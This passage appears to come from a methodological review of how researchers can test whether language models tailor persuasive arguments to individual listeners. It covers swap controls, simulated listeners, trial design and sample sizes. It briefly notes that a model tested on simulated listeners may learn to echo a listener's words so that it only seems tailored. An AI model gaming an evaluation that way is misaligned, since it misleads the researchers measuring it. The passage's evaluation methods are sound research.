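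*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) includes a similar control for a different task, predicting which of two answers a particular evaluator will prefer. The model is given examples of that evaluator's past judgements. These might help just by showing what the task involves, so the control replaces them with the same number of examples from other evaluators. An evaluator's own examples produced better predictions for 20 of 21 evaluators when judging which answer was more helpful, and for 15 of 21 when judging which was less harmful. The advantage was negligible with one example and grew with more, as expected if the model was learning about the individual.

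The result of a swap depends on how people are matched with the wrong messages. In the charity experiments by Caffier and colleagues, the falsely personalised appeals were written for people with roughly the opposite profile, which makes a loss of persuasiveness easier to detect than a random swap would. A message may also do badly because it is obviously meant for someone else. Researchers therefore also need to test a generic message, to find out whether the right message is unusually good or the wrong one is unusually bad.

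### Hiding and revealing the listener's views

The tests so far give the model a description of the listener, but in a real conversation it may have to learn the listener's views for itself. Researchers can compare a condition in which the model sees those views with one in which it doesn't, as Moore and colleagues did in MindGames. They can then record whether the model asks about the listener's views before arguing and uses the answers.

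Counting a model's questions shows whether it asks about the person, but not whether it uses the answers. To test that, researchers could pause a conversation after a question and continue it with different answers. If the model asks Dilip why he doesn't cook vegetarian meals, he could reply in one version that he has no time, and in another that his children won't eat them. The researchers would then generate several continuations of each version. If arguments from different versions overlap as much as arguments from the same version, Dilip's answer didn't affect what the model argued.

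Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) make a comparable distinction for writing style in *APM*. A model in their benchmark has to work out from a user's earlier prompts whether the user prefers, for example, persuasive replies. The best method they tested used a trained classifier to guess the preference and pass it to the model. With two earlier conversations per user, a Qwen model's personalised reply scored higher than its ordinary reply for 1.79 times as many users as it scored lower. When the researchers gave the model the true preference, the ratio was 2.88, so the model could adapt its style considerably better than the classifier's guesses allowed. With the classifier's guesses, the ratio rose from 1.52 with one earlier conversation to 2.21 with four.

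*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether a model can predict a listener's desires and beliefs and a suitable persuasive strategy. The paper's reasoning method helped a small Qwen model outperform GPT-5 by 22.8% on beliefs, but by only 1.2% on desires. A model that scores well could tailor its arguments, but it might not do so when arguing on its own.

Several things can distort a comparison between hiding a listener's views from the model and revealing them. A talkative listener will volunteer their views, and an instruction to "consider the listener's needs" may prompt questions that the model wouldn't normally ask. A model may also ask everyone "What matters most to you?" as a routine courtesy. The revealed condition also gives the model more text about the topic, which might improve its arguments for any listener. Adding a condition in which the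 model receives someone else's views would control for this.

### Replaying the conversation

A person may change their mind because the argument suited them or because the persuader sounded confident. A replay can help separate these causes. Researchers extract the facts from the transcript and calculate what a simulated listener with fixed values would have decided after hearing them. Moore and colleagues did this with their rational bot, which would not have been persuaded in most of the conversations where o3 persuaded a person.

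The original replays of each conversation used only the values of the person who took part. Replaying it with other people's values as well would test for tailoring. Suppose the facts Owen heard would convince 60% of simulated listeners who share his values but start out knowing different things. If the same facts would also convince 55% of listeners with other values, the persuader chose facts that suit nearly anyone. If they would convince only 15%, it chose facts for someone like Owen.

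A replay counts only the facts on the researchers' list. If the list for the school lunch game leaves out queues, a persuader who notices that a listener hates queuing gets no credit for mentioning queues. The simulated listener also can't change what it values during a conversation, as people can. A poor result in a replay is therefore weaker evidence than a good one.

### Why a changed message isn't enough

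Ruth's message may differ from Owen's only because the model flatters her, changes its tone or relies on a stereotype about her age. Any of these would help a judge guess which listener a message was written for, and a stereotype would also change the arguments.

The change counts as successful tailoring only if it follows what the listener actually believes and helps with that listener more than with others. Swapping the messages between listeners tests the second condition. To test the first, researchers can change one belief in a description while keeping the age, gender and job the same, then change those details while keeping the beliefs the same. If Dilip now has plenty of time but hates the taste of beans, the message should no longer mention chickpeas. If he changes from a 30-year-old nurse to a 60-year-old plumber but is still short of time, it should still mention them.

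Spohn and colleagues found a way to make stereotypes useless. Each simulated user in their benchmark has a trait that shows in the way they write, such as enthusiasm. A hidden table, *C*, connects traits to preferences at random. In one run, enthusiastic users may prefer persuasive replies, and in the next they may prefer replies that aren't persuasive. If *a* lists a user's traits, the user's preferences are *p* = *Ca*. The reward for a reply *y* is then:

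$$r = \sum_j p_j \, J_j(y)$$

*J_j*(*y*) is a judge's score for how strongly the reply shows quality *j*, such as persuasiveness. *p_j* is positive if the user likes that quality and negative if the user dislikes it.

A model that ignores the user earns an average reward of zero, whatever the quality being scored and however biased the judge, provided that the researchers draw the table independently of the users and the replies. For example, if a judge gives every reply 8 for persuasiveness, the model gains 8 when such users like persuasive replies according to the table and loses 8 when they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. Only a model that has learned something about the user's preferences can average above zero.

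The same method could work for arguments. Researchers would randomly assign simulated listeners their reasons for eating meat, regardless of age, gender or politics. MindGames already assigns its bot's likes and dislikes randomly. A model that relied on stereotypes would then choose the wrong argument as often as the right one. But age and politics do give some clues about real people's reasons, so a model that uses those clues sensibly would do worse in the test than in ordinary life.

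Without such a safeguard, an evaluator can mistake a reply that only sounds personalised for one that is. Spohn and colleagues told a Qwen model to "act as if it knows the user well" but gave it no information about the user. A model judge rated its reply 1.78 for personalisation, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary reply.

### A trial with three groups

Researchers could combine several of these tests in one trial with people. Participants would first rate their agreement with a statement, such as "people should eat less meat", from 0 to 100 and explain their view in writing. They would then be randomly assigned to read one of three kinds of message:

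- Generic: a message the model wrote without any information about the reader.
- Tailored: a message the model wrote using the participant's own explanation.
- Mismatched: a tailored message for another participant, who gave a similar rating for different reasons.

Afterwards, they would rate their agreement again.

Every tailored message would go to two people, the participant it was written for and someone in the mismatched group. Those two groups would then read the same texts, so neither could have better-written messages. The generic messages would be different texts, so all the messages should have the same length and number of factual claims, perhaps 200 words and six claims. Otherwise, a longer or denser message may persuade people for reasons unrelated to tailoring. The researchers could generate several drafts and keep those that fit. A model could count the claims. In the *Levers*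 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The researchers would also remove explicit references to the reader from all the messages. To help interpret the result, they would measure before the trial how much the tailored arguments overlap and ask blind judges to guess who each message was written for.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
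|---|---|
| Tailored messages persuade more than both other kinds | The model chose arguments that suited its readers, and this made them more persuasive |
| Tailored and generic messages do equally well, and mismatched ones do worse | The tailored messages fit their readers, but the generic arguments suited most people just as well |
| All three do equally well | The arguments hardly differed, or the differences didn't matter to readers |
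| Tailored and mismatched messages do equally well, but differently from generic ones | Asking for a tailored message changed how the model wrote, whoever the reader was |

The overlap scores would help explain a tie between all three. If the tailored messages contained much the same arguments for everyone, the model didn't tailor them. If the arguments differed and the judges could tell who they were for, the readers must have found them about equally persuasive.

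Fixing the number of claims makes the comparison fair but the trial less realistic. A tailored message to Dilip might need only the claim about chickpeas, and five more could dilute it. In ordinary use, a model could also include that claim among 30 others. The trial would measure the value of choosing the right content, not how persuasive a model could be at its best.

### How many people the trial needs

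The trial would have to be very large to detect the average gain of 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personalisation. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

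Here *δ* is the difference to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of people's ratings. The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. The first is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power, which means the trial would detect a real difference of size *δ* four times out of five.

If the standard deviation is 25 points, which is an assumption, the calculation is:

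$$n = \frac{2 \times 25^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.43^2} \approx 53{,}000$$

The three groups together would need about 159,000 people.

The researchers can reduce this number by adjusting for participants' initial opinions, which account for much of the variation in final ratings and have nothing to do with the message. If initial and final ratings have a correlation of *ρ*, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − *ρ*². With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.36, and each group needs about 19,000 people.

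A correlation of 0.8 is also an assumption. Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 across 20 health trials, but those trials measured people again between a week and two years later, and the correlation tended to fall as the interval grew. In a persuasion trial, the two ratings may be ten minutes apart, so a higher correlation is plausible.

The table shows the number of people needed in each group for differences of various sizes.

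| Difference to detect | No adjustment | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 points | 53,000 | 40,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 7,400 | 3,500 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 1,800 | 900 |

Most persuasion trials are designed to detect much larger effects. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a trial with a target of 500 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations with 90% power. A difference of 0.43 points is 0.017 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25. A trial of ordinary size that finds no benefit from tailoring therefore can't rule out a gain as small as the one in the *Levers* study.

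Even a trial with three groups of 19,000 people would be feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 people over three studies, but it may be a poor use of money. The 0.43-point average includes cases where the models may not have used the information well. The effect may be larger if researchers first check that the tailored messages differ as intended.

Researchers could also recruit people whom the generic argument is unlikely to suit. Among people like Dilip, a good tailored message might be worth 2 points or more, and a trial could detect that with about 900 people in each group. The result would apply only to people like him, but it would show whether the model can tailor an argument when tailoring matters.

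### Simulated listeners

Running these tests on simulated listeners would be much cheaper. A language model can simulate thousands of people in an afternoon, and many researchers already use models this way. *ARGUS*, for instance, reports that its arguments shift the views of resistant listeners simulated by models. Such results are useful only if arguments sway models for the same reasons they sway people.

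Chen, Chen and Li tested this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters mark the replies that changed their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had persuaded the poster. Eight models played the poster and decided, for each reply separately, whether it would change their view.

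The models agreed with the people only slightly. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models misjudged 41–46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for random guessing. They agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so using several models as listeners would not average out the errors.

Some models rejected too many replies and others accepted too many. Of all GLM-4.7's judgements, 30.9% wrongly rejected a successful reply and 13.4% wrongly accepted an unsuccessful one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 8.0% and 37.6%. They nearly reversed, to 38.2% and 8.6%, when the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an observer instead of playing the poster. A researcher could therefore make the same persuader look strong or weak by changing whether the prompt asks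 the model to play the listener or predict the listener's reaction.

Models and people also responded differently to some features of a reply. Both found longer replies and replies with links more persuasive. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply used different vocabulary from their post (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no effect), while models were less likely to (0.91). Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 41.7% of people and 24.3% of models, but made up just 1% of the total.

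The difference in vocabulary makes tailoring especially hard to test. A persuader can seem to tailor its argument by repeating what the listener has said. If simulated listeners reward that, a model trained or tested on them may learn to echo Dilip's complaint about his evenings, when he would be persuaded by something he hasn't thought of, such as the tinned chickpeas.

The study probably somewhat understates the models' ability. The models had only the poster's writing to work from, and the forum's labels are imperfect, since a poster who changed their mind later in the discussion may still count as unpersuaded by the first reply. Chen and colleagues also compared the models with the posters themselves, not with other people guessing the posters' reactions, and those people might guess badly too.

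Giving simulated listeners a fuller background makes them more consistent. Zhuang and colleagues checked the personal statements that their simulated listeners made in conversation against the descriptions they were playing. The descriptions supported 85% of the statements when listeners had a complete background, and 63% when they had only basic facts and an initial opinion. Even with a complete background, about one personal statement in seven was invented or contradicted the description, so an attentive persuader could tailor its argument to something untrue.

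The choice of model still made a large difference. Using no special strategy, DeepSeek persuaded 25.2% of the listeners played by GPT-5 nano, 19.5% of those played by DeepSeek itself and 4.9% of those played by a Qwen model, even though the listeners' backgrounds were the same each time. The model that judged whether each attempt had succeeded also changed, so some of the variation may come from the judging. Either way, the success rates reflect the simulation at least as much as the persuader. The ranking of three persuasion methods was the same with all three models, so comparisons between persuaders may be more reliable than the rates.

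In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability*, Moore and colleagues found that changing the simulated listener could change which leading models ranked as the most persuasive. They compared ordinary language models playing the listener with a listener whose beliefs they stored in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For example, the belief that social media makes people stupid might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention span. For this second listener, a language model split each message into separate claims, a program used them to adjust the probabilities, and the language model then wrote the reply.

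GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations and changes of belief looked, from 0 to 100. The listener with the network scored 81, real people scored 80 and an ordinary model scored 65. Adding a description of the linked beliefs to the ordinary model, without the program to update them, didn't help. These ratings come from a model, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison with how particular people changed their minds.

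Human judges aren't a perfect standard either. The people in Zhang, Liu and August's study rated 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones, and every model judge rated personalised answers higher on average than the people did. But the human raters agreed with one another only moderately, and they were judging answers meant for someone else. Dilip is the final judge of whether an argument suits him, so simulated listeners are best used to find promising messages that researchers then test on real people.
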